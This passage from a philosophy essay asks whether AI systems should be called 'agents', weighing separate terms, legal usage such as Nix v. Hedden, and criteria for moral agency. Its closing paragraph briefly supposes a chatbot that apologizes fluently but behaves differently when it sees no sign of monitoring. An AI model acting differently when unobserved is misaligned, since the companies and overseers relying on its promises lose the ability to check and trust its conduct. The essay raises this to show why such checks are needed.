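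A common scale may also lead people to think that machines should gain standing as they move up it. Chai and Railton compare AI agents to children, who become responsible partly by exercising more autonomy, and suggest that AI agents might increasingly take part in decisions that affect them. But democracies don't assign political standing by measuring people's capacities. Eighteen-year-olds get the vote whether or not they plan well, and pensioners keep it if they become forgetful. A machine that outscored them on all seven capacities would still need some other claim to be their political equal.

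### A separate word for machines

If people ignore qualifiers, a different word might work better. Schreiber (2024), in *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, recommends replacing "actor" with Latour's word "actant", but for both humans and machines. He argues that attributing agency to machines takes nothing away from humans, because both can take part in agency without having to divide it between them. That may be right, but a new shared word would not resolve Suchman's complaint.

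A word for machines alone, such as "automaton" or "delegate", would at least stop readers from assuming that an engineer's "agent" has a conscience. It would be most useful in contracts, product labels and instructions to juries, where somebody can enforce its use. But it might soon come to mean the same thing as "agent". "Computer" used to mean a person whose job was to do calculations, and people began using the word for machines once machines did the same job. If people think software has intentions because of how it behaves, they will probably think so whatever we call it.

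Separate words would make it harder for researchers to compare animals, groups and machines. The lever test measures the same thing in a rat and a program, namely whether it stops doing something when the result loses its value. If only the rat could be called "goal-directed", a paper reporting that both had passed would need two terms for one finding. Dung also points out that an account which rules out artificial agency from the start can't describe how AI systems differ in agency. A critic such as Barandiaran would answer that the differences are real but are not differences in agency. Even so, it is better to find that out by studying the systems than to decide it in advance by definition.

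Lawmakers and scientists don't have to use the same word for the same thing. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables for import duties. It accepted that botanists class them as fruit, and botanists continued to do so after the ruling. A legislature could similarly call shopping software an "automated tool" in a consumer law without asking biologists or computer scientists to stop calling it an agent.

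### A broad class with further conditions

We already call some animals agents without blaming them for what they do. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, for example, Himma counts dogs as agents but thinks only people are rational agents, because only they can deliberate about reasons.

By the same logic, calling machines agents is harmless if moral and political agency need further conditions. But dogs are safe from prosecution because nearly everyone agrees that they don't meet those conditions, and people haven't always thought this about animals. In 1386 a court in Falaise, Normandy, had a sow executed for killing a child.

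People disagree about what a machine would need, beyond agency, to be a moral agent. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency requires capacities such as action, the possession of moral concepts and responsiveness to moral reasons, and that none of these requires consciousness. Someone who accepts this and also counts machines as agents has already granted them the capacity for action. This effect of the broad definition is harmless, because a machine that really had all the capacities would be a moral agent and we ought to recognise it as one.

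People may wrongly assume that a machine with some of the capacities that make up agency has the rest. Unlike a dog, which can't claim to understand why biting is wrong, a chatbot can apologize fluently and promise to do better, whether or not it understands either. A company that wanted to rely on such a promise would have to check whether the system behaved differently the next time, including when there was no sign that it was being monitored.
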